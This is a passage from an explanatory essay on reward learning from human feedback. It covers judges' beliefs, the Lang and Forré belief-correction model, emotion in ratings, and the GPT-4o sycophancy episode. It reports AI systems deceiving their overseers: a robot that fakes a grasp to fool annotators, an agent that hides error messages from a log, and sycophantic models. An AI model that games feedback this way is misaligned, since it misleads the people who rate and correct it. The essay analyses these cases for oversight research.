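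Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one thought it could not pass through walls and the other thought the grid wrapped around, so they placed very different values on the other corners. The judges compared clips of random movement and chose between them by bootstrapped return, making random errors.

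The learner recovered the same reward function from both judges. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. Multiplying one judge's values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. Showing only clips that ended in the same cell sped up learning, especially when the values were large.

That is a lot of data for 25 cells, and an error of 0.1 is not always small enough. In the three-state example with a goal worth 100, an error of about 2% of the reward range is enough to trap the agent in the intermediate state. The grid can tolerate larger errors because the robot can stay at its goal.

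The simulated judges also chose in exactly the way that the learner assumed. Marklund and Van Roy worked out what would happen if they had not, supposing unlimited data and a learner that knows how the environment works. The entries show whether the learned reward matches what the judge wants:

| How the judge scores clips | Learner fits partial return | Learner fits cumulative advantage | Learner fits bootstrapped return |
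|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row. If the judge ignores the future, the model sets V to zero. But it fails when a judge with wrong beliefs scores actions by comparing them with the best one. In the row of seven cells, such a judge might think that moving left from the left end takes the robot straight to the treasure. She would give that action a perfect score of 0 even in a clip where the robot hits the wall and stays put. Because the mistake is in the score of the step itself, the learner treats it as a reward, and an agent trained on it would push against the wall forever.

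So the method's claim not to need correct beliefs depends on whether people score what an action led to or what they think it should have led to. The evidence doesn't settle this. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues report in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that, in earlier research, regret fitted human choices better than the partial return did. But that research used environments without chance, where regret is equivalent to a score very close to the bootstrapped return. Marklund and colleagues also cite experiments by Ho and colleagues (2015) in which people teaching an agent often graded an action against the best one. But those people were giving rewards and punishments, and may judge clips differently.

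The method also assumes that the judge sees correctly what happened in the clip.

### What the judge thinks the agent can do

The future that a judge imagines depends on how skilful she thinks the agent is. Dandekar and colleagues propose a model in which a clip's score is

Σ γᵗ × A_belief(s_t, a_t)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. A_belief is the advantage of an action (its value minus the value of the state) if the agent then behaves as the judge expects. The regret model has the same form, but in it the judge always expects perfect behaviour.

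Their example is a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one away from it. Suppose the short road gains 10 points for the time it saves, and a fall loses 1,000. The short road is better only if the chance of falling is below 1%. An annotator who watches the car drive perfectly along the cliff, and assumes it will always drive like that, will prefer the short road. If training produces a car that falls 2% of the time, following her preference gains 10 points per trip but loses an average of 20 from falls.

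Marklund and Van Roy's method would treat her confidence in the car as part of V and discard it. Dandekar and colleagues instead want her to have the right belief when she answers. In their experiment, they trained the policy directly on the preferences, so the learner had no separate planning step in which to replace her estimate of the car's ability with a better one.

### An ideal belief that need not be true

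Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by considering every way of labelling a fixed set of clip pairs. The best labels are those from which training produces the policy with the highest return under the true reward function, and an ideal belief is one that leads annotators to give those labels. The researchers don't propose calculating this belief in practice.

They tested the idea on a grid of seven by seven cells with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random on a certain share of steps, and simulated annotators assumed a share that could be wrong. These are the average returns of the trained agents:

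| Random moves the annotator assumes | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent moved at random on 10% of steps, it did better with annotators who thought it never moved at random. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as accurate, but by their definition the false belief was better in this case.

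They also give a bound on the return that a wrong belief can cost. If an annotator's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

return of the trained policy ≥ best return after training − δ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and δ at 2, the loss is at most 20. A tighter bound accounts for how often the agent reaches the state. If the agent spends 5% of its discounted time there, the loss is at most 1. The proof assumes that annotators compare single steps without random errors and that the trained policy follows all their preferences. It also assumes that the agent learns about each state separately, which a neural network does not do.

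The proof appears to need the further assumption that the ideal belief is true. Suppose a safe road earns 0 and a risky road leads to a fork where one turning earns 1 and the other loses 1. After training, the agent will always take the turning that earns 1. With γ at 0.9, an annotator who gives it a 51% chance of doing so values the risky road at 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so she prefers it. Her labels produce the best policy, so her belief counts as ideal. An annotator who gives it a 49% chance values the risky road at −0.018 and prefers the safe one, so the agent earns 0.9 less. The two estimates differ by only 0.036, so the bound would limit the loss to 0.36. If we measured the second annotator's error against the risky road's true value of 0.9, the bound would hold.

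### The priming study

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dandekar and colleagues showed people clips of a simulated self-driving car. They first divided the participants at random into three groups. One group watched the car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In one clip of each pair, the car drove faster but left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle it could have stayed behind.

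Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the checks for attention and data quality, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to leave 46 in each of the three groups. They then averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes chose the safer clips more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. If we drew one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crashes gave safer answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

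Participants also wrote about which skills the car needed to learn, and a language model rated how safe their comments made the car sound. Comments from the group that had seen the crashes got lower ratings, which supports the view that the video changed that group's beliefs about the car. But a crash can also make people more cautious or afraid, and the study doesn't show how much of the change came from belief alone.

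### Training annotators to fit the model

A designer can also keep the choice model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to do this. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle paid for each move, collected coins and earned 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers had set these rewards, so they could check whether the answers fitted a given model and whether a learner recovered the right reward function.

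Showing people (about 40 in each group) the partial return or regret of each clip moved their answers towards whichever model the researchers were aiming for. Designers could not do this in ordinary use, because calculating these figures requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

Teaching people to calculate the scores themselves also worked for both models, with ten people in each group. When people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, the training still had an effect for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out.

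The simplest method was to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards the partial return, but the question about decisions produced no significant shift towards regret. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants for poor understanding or inattention, which left only nine people in each group. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage another model moved people significantly towards regret.

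Answers that fit the model better usually led to a better learned reward, but not always. People trained to use the partial return followed it closely, but reward-learning algorithms did worse with their answers than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

The researchers say their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible in the game, where people applied rewards they had been taught by the researchers. It would be harder to check with annotators who bring their own goals, because nobody knows their reward functions beforehand.

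Whether such influence is legitimate depends on what it does to the annotator and how the designer uses her answers. Asking about immediate outcomes seems acceptable, because she knows what the question leaves out and can answer honestly while still disliking the faster route. But the designer must then treat her answer as being only about immediate outcomes. If the clip of the cliff road ends before any fall, she may correctly say that it had the better immediate outcome, and a designer who took this as advice about which road to use would misread her.

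Training annotators with practice and feedback is riskier. An annotator's answers may differ from the model's predictions because she cares about something the model omits, such as how the third capture compares with the first. Correcting her answers would remove the only sign that the model was wrong, so a good fit afterwards would not be evidence that it was right.

Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation in videos that show what an agent can do. They recommend showing a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, and they object to hiding its failures to obtain particular labels. They argue that misleading annotators makes the labels less reliable and undermines the annotators' autonomy. Experiments can test the claim about reliability, and in the grid with 10% random moves, an overly favourable belief helped. In a case like that, the only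 one of these objections that still applies is the one about autonomy, which is a value judgement.

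## Judges who are wrong about what the system did

Marklund and Van Roy's method lets a learner discard a judge's mistaken forecasts, but only if the judge correctly sees what happened in the clip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes annotators who misread the clips while training a simulated robot to grasp a ball. The robot put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The annotators approved of the apparent grasp, and the robot learned to produce the illusion.

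OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. Such a fix requires designers to notice the trick and know what would expose it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* considers more general remedies, such as asking annotators only easy questions or giving them an AI assistant, but finds it unclear how practical these are. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier research in which simple ways of supporting annotators seemed to succeed, and concludes that the annotators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so this kind of support may become less effective.

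Leaving the mistakes in the data is risky. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies an agent that predicts whether computer code is correct and receives feedback based on an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes errors in training, and the way they arise can be learned, a robustly capable agent is certain to generalise in undesirable ways. Training only on cases that the evaluator gets right is not a complete solution. If she would make mistakes elsewhere, and the training method has no tendency to favour honest agents over other capable ones, it may produce an agent that simulates her judgement and whose answers in training look the same as honest ones.

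Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose keeping the mistaken feedback and interpreting it in light of what the annotator believed the system did. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors.) If an annotator rates a clip highly because she mistakenly believes the hand has grasped the ball, her rating is evidence of how much she values a grasp, but not evidence in favour of holding a hand in front of a ball.

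### Crediting the rating to what she believed

The model has three parts:

- The feature set lists the things the annotator cares about, such as how many balls the robot grasps and how many glasses it knocks over.
- The ontology, λ, takes a trajectory ξ, meaning everything that really happened, and returns the amount of each feature in it.
- The feature-belief function, ε, takes an observation o, meaning what the annotator saw, and returns the amount of each feature that she believes was there.

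Each feature i also has a value w_i, which the learner wants to find. The true return of a trajectory and the observation return, which determines her feedback, are

G(ξ) = Σ w_i × λ_i(ξ)

G_obs(o) = Σ w_i × ε_i(o)

The values are the same in both lines. The learner infers them from the judge's feedback and beliefs, then uses them to score what really happened.

Suppose the annotator watches two clips. In the first, she believes that the robot grasped one ball and knocked nothing over, which we can write as (1, 0), and she gives it a 5. In the second, she believes that it grasped a ball and knocked over a glass, (1, 1), and she gives it a 3. The first rating shows that a grasp is worth 5. The second gives 5 + w₂ = 3, so a fallen glass is worth −2. Now suppose the first clip was the illusion and the second was just as it seemed:

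| Clip | Believed features | Rating | Real features | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | (1, 0) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Real grasp, glass falls | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) | 3 |

A learner that took the ratings at face value would rank a robot that only seemed to pick up the ball above a clumsy one that actually did. The corrected scores reverse that ranking.

If the annotator only compared the clips, the learner would have just the difference of 2 between them. That would still be enough to set the value of a fallen glass at −2. To find the value of a grasp, the learner would need another clip, in which she believes the robot grasped nothing.

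An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), describes beliefs as probabilities over whole histories. In one of its examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the annotator sees. Suppose the log is empty and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error. If a hidden error is worth −5 to her, she will mark the log down by 0.5. If the agent did hide an error, she should mark it down by the full 5.

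This is a special case of the feature model in which each possible history is a feature, and the believed amount of that feature is the probability she gives the history. Nobody could hold a separate probability for every history of a long computer session, but an annotator might well have an opinion about a few of its features.

### Ambiguity and completeness

Feedback doesn't always determine the values. Suppose the annotator believes that one clip shows one grasp and no fallen glass, (1, 0), and another shows two grasps and no fallen glass, (2, 0), and she rates them 5 and 10. A grasp is then worth 5, but the value of a fallen glass could be −2, −200 or even 3, because she didn't believe a glass fell in either clip.

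Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all changes to the values that would leave all of her feedback the same. They call a belief model complete if none of those changes would alter the score of anything that could really happen. If the robot works in a room without glasses, the two clips above are enough to make the model complete, because the unknown value never affects a score. If the room has glasses, her feedback doesn't determine whether the robot should avoid them.

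Completeness holds exactly when every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the annotator has believed in. No weighted sum of (1, 0) and (2, 0) gives (1, 1), so a real grasp with a fallen glass has no definite score. The same problem arises if she believes that every grasp knocks over a glass. From ratings of 3 for (1, 1) and 6 for (2, 2), the learner can infer only that a grasp and a fallen glass are together worth 3, so a grasp without a fallen glass could have any value.

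How completely her ratings reveal her values depends on how varied her beliefs are, and those beliefs don't have to be true. If she wrongly thought a glass fell in the second clip, her rating of 3 still shows how much she minds a glass falling. In principle, an annotator who is wrong about every clip could reveal her values completely, provided the learner knows what she believed each time.

A learner that is wrong about the judge's beliefs can make matters worse. Suppose the designer assumes that she saw through the illusion and enters (0, 0) for the first clip. If the only features are grasps and fallen glasses, no values can explain her rating of 5, so the designer will at least find out that something is wrong. But if the features also include "hand in front of the ball", the learner can give that feature a value of 5, which will train the robot to repeat the trick.

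### Covering: a model that is good enough

Designers will rarely know exactly which features an annotator has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if, whatever values the person has, some set of values in the covering model gives each trajectory and each observation the same score as the other model does.

For example, suppose the annotator thinks in terms of "mess", the number of glasses knocked over plus the number broken, while the designer lists these as separate features. If each unit of mess is worth −2 to her, the designer's model can match her by giving each feature a weight of −2. The model still matches her if the designer is wrong about which of the two she thought had happened, as long as the total is right.

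Lang and Forré prove that a covering model is enough to recover the true return if it is also complete. If the model is covering, at least one set of values fits the judge's feedback and scores real events correctly. If it is also complete, every other set that fits her feedback scores real events the same way, so the learner can use whichever set it finds.

These two conditions are in tension. A longer list of features is more likely to cover what the annotator cares about, but the same feedback then has to determine more values. If she has only ever believed that glasses fall and break together, her feedback can't determine how much of the −4 the designer's model should assign to falling and how much to breaking. Her own model would not have this problem, because it has only one feature.

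### Borrowing the beliefs from a foundation model

It is impractical to write down by hand what an annotator believes about each of thousands of clips, so Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. Its internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may encode many of the concepts people use. Designers would adapt the model to mimic the annotator and give it what she saw, and its representations would stand in for her believed features. The learner would use her feedback to fit values to these representations, then apply the same values to representations of what really happened.

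Lang and Forré call this a preliminary proposal. They prove theorems about belief models but do not build one from a foundation model or test whether it improves a learned reward. In a convincing test, researchers who know what really happened in a task would mislead annotators about it, then check whether the corrected reward is closer to the annotators' goals than the uncorrected one.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that for highly capable models, a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and read as its degree of belief, predicts its responses to new prompts well. This is encouraging, but these beliefs are the model's own, and Lang and Forré need a model that can represent somebody else's mistake. For the robot hand, the adapted model would have to represent the ball as grasped. If it detected the trick when the annotator didn't,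 the learner would again get the wrong entry of (0, 0).

There is also evidence that language models can imitate human expectations. *Foundation Priors* (2025) discusses a 2023 paper by Bybee, who used language models to generate economic expectations from historical news. These expectations matched surveys and showed human biases. However, they were written outputs about the economy, and the proposal needs internal representations of what one annotator thinks she saw in one clip.

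Representing what really happened may be the harder problem. If the designers knew this for every clip, they could tell the annotator and ask her to rate it again. The method is most useful when nobody can check what happened, so the learner has to rely on a model whose representations capture more than people can see. Asking the agent for an account is no safer, since it may have learned to give accounts that annotators would believe. Lang and Forré's proposal uses representations instead of reports, which might avoid this problem, but their theorems don't settle whether it does, so it has to be tested empirically.

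### What the method takes as given

The theorems assume that value adds up linearly across the features, which is less restrictive than it sounds. Adding a feature is enough to represent diminishing returns, as with the chess player's captures. Lang and Forré also point out that a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", fits anybody. The real amount of goodness is the true return, the believed amount is the score that the annotator's feedback implies, and the feature's value is 1.

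The trivial model is useless for learning, because a designer would have to know how good every trajectory was before filling in the ontology. It resembles explaining the umbrella woman's behavior by saying that she wants to do exactly what she does. So the assumption of linearity has little content by itself. A useful model also needs a list of features for which somebody can find out the real amounts, and the amounts the annotator believes are there, without already knowing what the annotator values.

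The method also needs a belief model that is correct, or at least covers the correct one. The designer can't infer this model from the annotator's ratings alone. She might rate the illusion 5 because she was fooled and values grasping, or because she saw exactly what happened and likes how it looks. The designer could ask her what she saw, or show her the scene from the side and see whether she changes her rating.

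The second woman's case brings out the last assumption, that the annotator cares what happened and not only how it looked. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* makes a strong case that people usually do. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures from two possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so he ranks the two about equally, even though he would prefer the world without the genocide. *The pointers problem distilled* warns that an AI learning only from such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value, and so would treat suffering that nobody could see as acceptable.

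Still, the assumption is sometimes false. A film director who rates simulated hands for a shot may not mind whether they touch the ball, as long as the audience thinks they do. "Looks like a grasp" is then a feature she values, and the illusion has it, so applying the correction would remove what she wanted.

### Errors that a second camera can settle

Correcting the annotator's mistake about the robot hand seems uncontroversial. A second camera can show her where the hand is, and she would presumably then withdraw her rating, since the task was to grasp the ball.

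Designers can sometimes measure how often a judge makes such errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents that operate ordinary software, using an automated judge to determine from the screen whether they succeeded. The researchers measured how often the judge passed failures and failed successes on tasks they had set aside, and used these rates to correct the reward. To see why the rates help, suppose a judge passes 90% of real successes, 20% of failures, and 55% of all attempts. If x is the true share of successes, then 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.55, so x is 50%.

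Agents trained on the corrected reward scored 0.014 to 0.085 higher in all six reported comparisons, where scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.44. The method assumes that the error rates stay roughly fixed. According to the paper, a judge of this kind may also overestimate success because of superficial visual cues, which is how the robot hand fooled people. The correction requires a set of cases where the researchers know the right answer, but it doesn't depend on whether success at these tasks is desirable.

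### Beliefs with no agreed answer

For some beliefs, there is no such set of cases. Suppose an annotator rates answers to a family that is planning a funeral. One answer recommends cremation because it costs less, and she marks it down by 4 because she believes that cremation keeps the dead from rising again. In Lang and Forré's terms, "prevents resurrection" is a feature with a value of −4 and a believed amount of 1. To correct her rating, the designer has to enter a real amount:

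| What the designer decides | Real amount | Effect on the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cremation prevents resurrection | 1 | −4 |
| Cremation does not prevent it | 0 | 0 |
| There is a 10% chance that it does | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| The feature is really "goes against the family's faith" | 1 if it does, otherwise 0 | −4 or 0 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the robot hand, but the designer can't get the number from a camera. A designer who enters 0 has taken a position on the resurrection, and the system will then recommend cremation as if the annotator had never objected. An entry of 0.1 is less extreme but still depends on the designer's own view of how likely the annotator's religion is to be true.

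Part of this is a factual question about whether the annotator is worried about the dead or thinks the system should respect whatever the family believes. The designer could ask her to rate the same answer for a secular family. If she no longer marks it down, the last row describes her better, and the system can apply her view without anyone having to judge whether her religion is true. If she marks it down just as much, the designer must decide whether the belief is an error to remove or part of what she values, because more ratings from her won't settle it.

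Moral beliefs are harder to fit into the model. Suppose the judge marks down a recipe for veal. She may believe the calves suffered, which someone could check by visiting the farm. She may also believe it is wrong to make calves suffer for food. Someone who thinks there are moral facts can say this second belief is true or false. On the view that moral judgements express attitudes, the second belief is already part of her values, and there is nothing to correct. A designer who treats "wrongness" as a feature and fills in its real amount comes close to using the trivial model of goodness. The system's scores would then come mostly from the designer's morality, and we would learn little from the judge's feedback beyond how much she cares about doing right.

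Political opinions often mix factual beliefs with preferences. An annotator may mark down an answer in favour of a higher minimum wage because she thinks the increase would destroy jobs. Its effect on jobs is a factual question, but economists disagree about it, so a designer who corrects her belief has to choose which economists to follow. She might also give the same rating even if she changed her mind about jobs, because she objects to the state setting wages at all. Adjusting her rating to correct her belief about jobs would then misrepresent her preference.

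A designer may correct an annotator's belief if there is a way to check it that doesn't already depend on the view in dispute. This is a better test than whether the annotator would accept the correction. Her acceptance is a good enough test for the robot hand, but an annotator who is certain that vaccines cause autism may refuse every study, and a medical assistant still shouldn't learn from her that vaccination is harmful. Her belief can be checked by comparing rates of autism in children who did and didn't have the vaccine, as vaccine studies do. There is no comparable way to check a belief in the resurrection. When a belief can't be checked this way, a designer who removes its effect from the annotator's ratings has overruled her, and should say so instead of reporting the change as noise removed from the data.

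## Emotion in feedback: error, evidence or part of the value

Feelings can affect a rating as much as beliefs can, and they are harder to check. A second camera could show whether the robot hand was holding the ball, but there is no similar test of whether an annotator was right to be frightened when she rated an answer. The fear may have distorted her judgement or improved it, or it may itself be something that a good answer would spare people. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have defended all of these views, and designers who hold different ones will score the same outputs differently.

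### One frightened rating, four scores

Suppose an annotator, on a calm day, rates four answers to a man whose 84-year-old father lives alone. The answers recommend leaving things as they are, an alarm the father can wear, a daily carer, and a care home. That evening she hears that a neighbour fell and lay on the kitchen floor all night. The next morning, still frightened, she rates the answers again. If m is her calm score for an answer and f is the change in that score, her second score is m + f.

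One option is to treat the change as a disturbance. The economist George Loewenstein, writing in 1996, grouped fear with hunger, pain and craving as "visceral factors". He argued that people handle mild ones sensibly, but that strong ones can make people act against their own interests, sometimes knowingly. A designer who thinks the annotator's fear was of this kind removes it:

score = (m + f) − f = m

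This assumes that she judges better when calm, which Kőszegi and Rabin's heroin addicts gave some reason to doubt.

Another option is to treat the fear as evidence. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* that, according to appraisal theories, an emotion arises from an evaluation of the situation, such as how threatening or controllable it is. An observer can therefore use Bayes' rule to infer the evaluation from the emotion. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the annotator sees a high risk or a low one. If people who see a high risk look frightened 80% of the time, and people who see a low risk do so 20% of the time, her frightened face raises the probability that she sees a high risk to 80%. Her fear is also evidence about what she wants. If she thinks the risk is low and is still very frightened, she must care a lot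 about the father's safety.

Suppose the designer asks her, and finds that the news raised her estimate of the chance of a bad fall this year from 5% to 20%. The true figure for men like the father is 10%, a third of the way between her two estimates. If her scores change in proportion to the risk she sees, a third of the change was justified:

score = m + f/3

This applies Lang and Forré's correction to the belief behind a feeling. Removing the fear altogether would have left her with the calm estimate, which was also wrong.

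The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are themselves judgements of value. On her view, fear for someone includes the judgement that he matters greatly to one's own life and that one cannot fully protect him. The annotator's fear would then be a recognition of how much is at stake, which she lacked on the calm day. If that judgement is also true, the designer should keep the second score:

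score = m + f

Critics reply that people's feelings often don't match their judgements. A passenger can sincerely judge that flying is safe and still be terrified. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call such emotions "recalcitrant". If the passenger's terror were a judgement, she would be contradicting herself, but she seems only to have a fear she can't get rid of. Babies and animals feel fear too, so Nussbaum has to say that judgements include evaluations nobody could put into words. Nussbaum's theory is most plausible for the annotator if her fear would fade once she thought the father was safe.

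The remaining option is to count feelings as part of the outcome. In the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, the worth of an outcome depends partly on what the rejected option would have brought. If the son decides against an alarm and his father falls, the fall is worse for the son because he knows an alarm might have helped. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) added feelings that come before the outcome, such as a patient's anxiety while she waits for a test result. Let a stand for the worry, guilt and regret that each answer would cause the son:

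score = m + a

The annotator's own fear doesn't enter this score, except as a hint about what the son might feel. With invented figures, the four approaches give:

| Answer | Fear removed: m | f | Belief corrected: m + f/3 | Fear kept: m + f | a | Son's feelings counted: m + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 7 | −12 | 3 | −5 | −4 | 3 |
| Alarm | 6 | −6 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
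| Daily carer | 4 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Care home | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The system recommends leaving the father as he is if it removes the fear, an alarm if it corrects the belief, a care home if it keeps the fear, and a carer if it counts the son's feelings. A designer could also combine approaches. For instance, correcting the belief and then adding the son's feelings would favour the carer here, but it would count the son's peace of mind twice if the annotator had already allowed for it in her calm score.

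Adding or subtracting an amount may also be the wrong way to represent an emotion. Liu and colleagues model it as a change in the priority of competing goals:

score = Σ w_i(s) × value_i

Here the weight w_i on each goal depends on the situation s. The researchers built a simulated explorer that needed energy, safety and achievements. One network had learned to act under any set of weights. A second learned which weights to use in each situation and was rewarded only for a higher goal, such as long survival. The explorer survived better than versions with fixed weights. The researchers don't claim to have modelled human emotion in full, but their result is a reason not to treat every change in someone's priorities as noise. An annotator who gives safety more weight when she is frightened may be responding well to danger. To tell whether she gave it too much, a designer would need to know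 which higher goal her fear should serve, whereas in the simulation the researchers chose that goal.

### Taking regret at its word

Regret seems easier to interpret than fear, because people who regret something usually say what they would rather have had. Armstrong has proposed the normative assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function. In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone.

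Without the assumption, her words reveal nothing about which gift she prefers. She didn't choose the gift, and a learner can explain what she says by supposing that she likes saying it. Let β be her reward for saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" whatever she receives. Let γ be the extra reward for saying it after getting a sword, and δ the extra reward for saying it after getting a phone. A rational person will speak as she does if

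β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0

For example, β could be 0, γ could be 1 and δ could be −1. Neither condition includes how much more she values the sword than the phone, so that amount could be 10 or −10.

If the learner assumes that her regret is accurate, that amount must be positive. This establishes what she wants but doesn't show that she is rational. An anti-rational person, who always does the opposite of what would serve her, might want the sword, try to lie about it and fail. To rule this out, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is glad to have it, her actions match her words. A learner could still suppose that she is rational in one and not the other, but that explanation is more complicated and becomes less plausible as she behaves consistently in more tests. A preference for simplicity is more useful here than in the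 general theorem because the assumption about regret has already established which gift she wants.

But people don't always mean what they say. Suppose 90 out of 100 people who receive the phone complain about it to a friend, but only 20 complain to the great-aunt who gave it to them. A learner that treated every statement as sincere would infer that most people like the phone when their great-aunts are in the room. To avoid this, it needs a rule for when regret is sincere, which would have to cover politeness, privacy and whether the person is really talking about the gift. Armstrong accepts that such a complicated rule largely cancels the benefit of simplicity. He suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, but the learner must then assume that those answers are correct.

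Sincere regret can also mislead. Someone who turned down a bad bet may regret it only because the bet happened to win, and someone who regrets every choice she makes tells the learner nothing about her preferences. *Normative assumptions* distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about an action. If a person wishes she had received the sword, we learn what she wants. If she says she should have stopped to think, we learn that she chose badly by her own standards, which helps the learner model her as partly irrational.

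Armstrong adds that the assumption about regret must be combined with others, or the system will simply minimise regret. It might do so by hiding from people what they had missed, or by assuring them after every decision that they had chosen well.

Armstrong proposes more broadly that people should first identify the emotions and the stories about themselves that matter to them. Designers would then train an AI to recognise these and use them to interpret people's answers. The labels would still come from people, but the proposal helps explain why we count some emotional influences as values. Armstrong adds a version of the rude-seller case in which the exchange is broadcast to the world. He thinks a lower offer is then perfectly rational, unlike one swayed by a random number. Most people's stories about themselves include pride and reputation, but not an attachment to random numbers.

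### The GPT-4o update and its ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users or flatter them. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

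OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the account doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

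A calculation shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer has the higher combined score when w is below about 44%, and the flattering answer does when w is above that. The users may have made no error in their ratings and simply enjoyed the flattering answer more.

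Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI gave more than one standard for judging what users really wanted. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This treats what users think later as a correction to what they thought at the time. OpenAI also appealed to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Flattery that kept a user happy for years would meet the first standard but still violate the second. OpenAI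 promised, too, to let users choose between several personalities, which would give them back some of the decision. In Coyne's terms, it was treating users partly as a source of evidence and partly as people with the authority to decide.

### What warmth does to accuracy

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what making a model warmer does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 responses from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version.

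The models answered questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The average increase for each task ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine, below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

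The gap between the warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |

Retraining alone is unlikely to have caused this effect. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Ordinary tests of broad knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed most of the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

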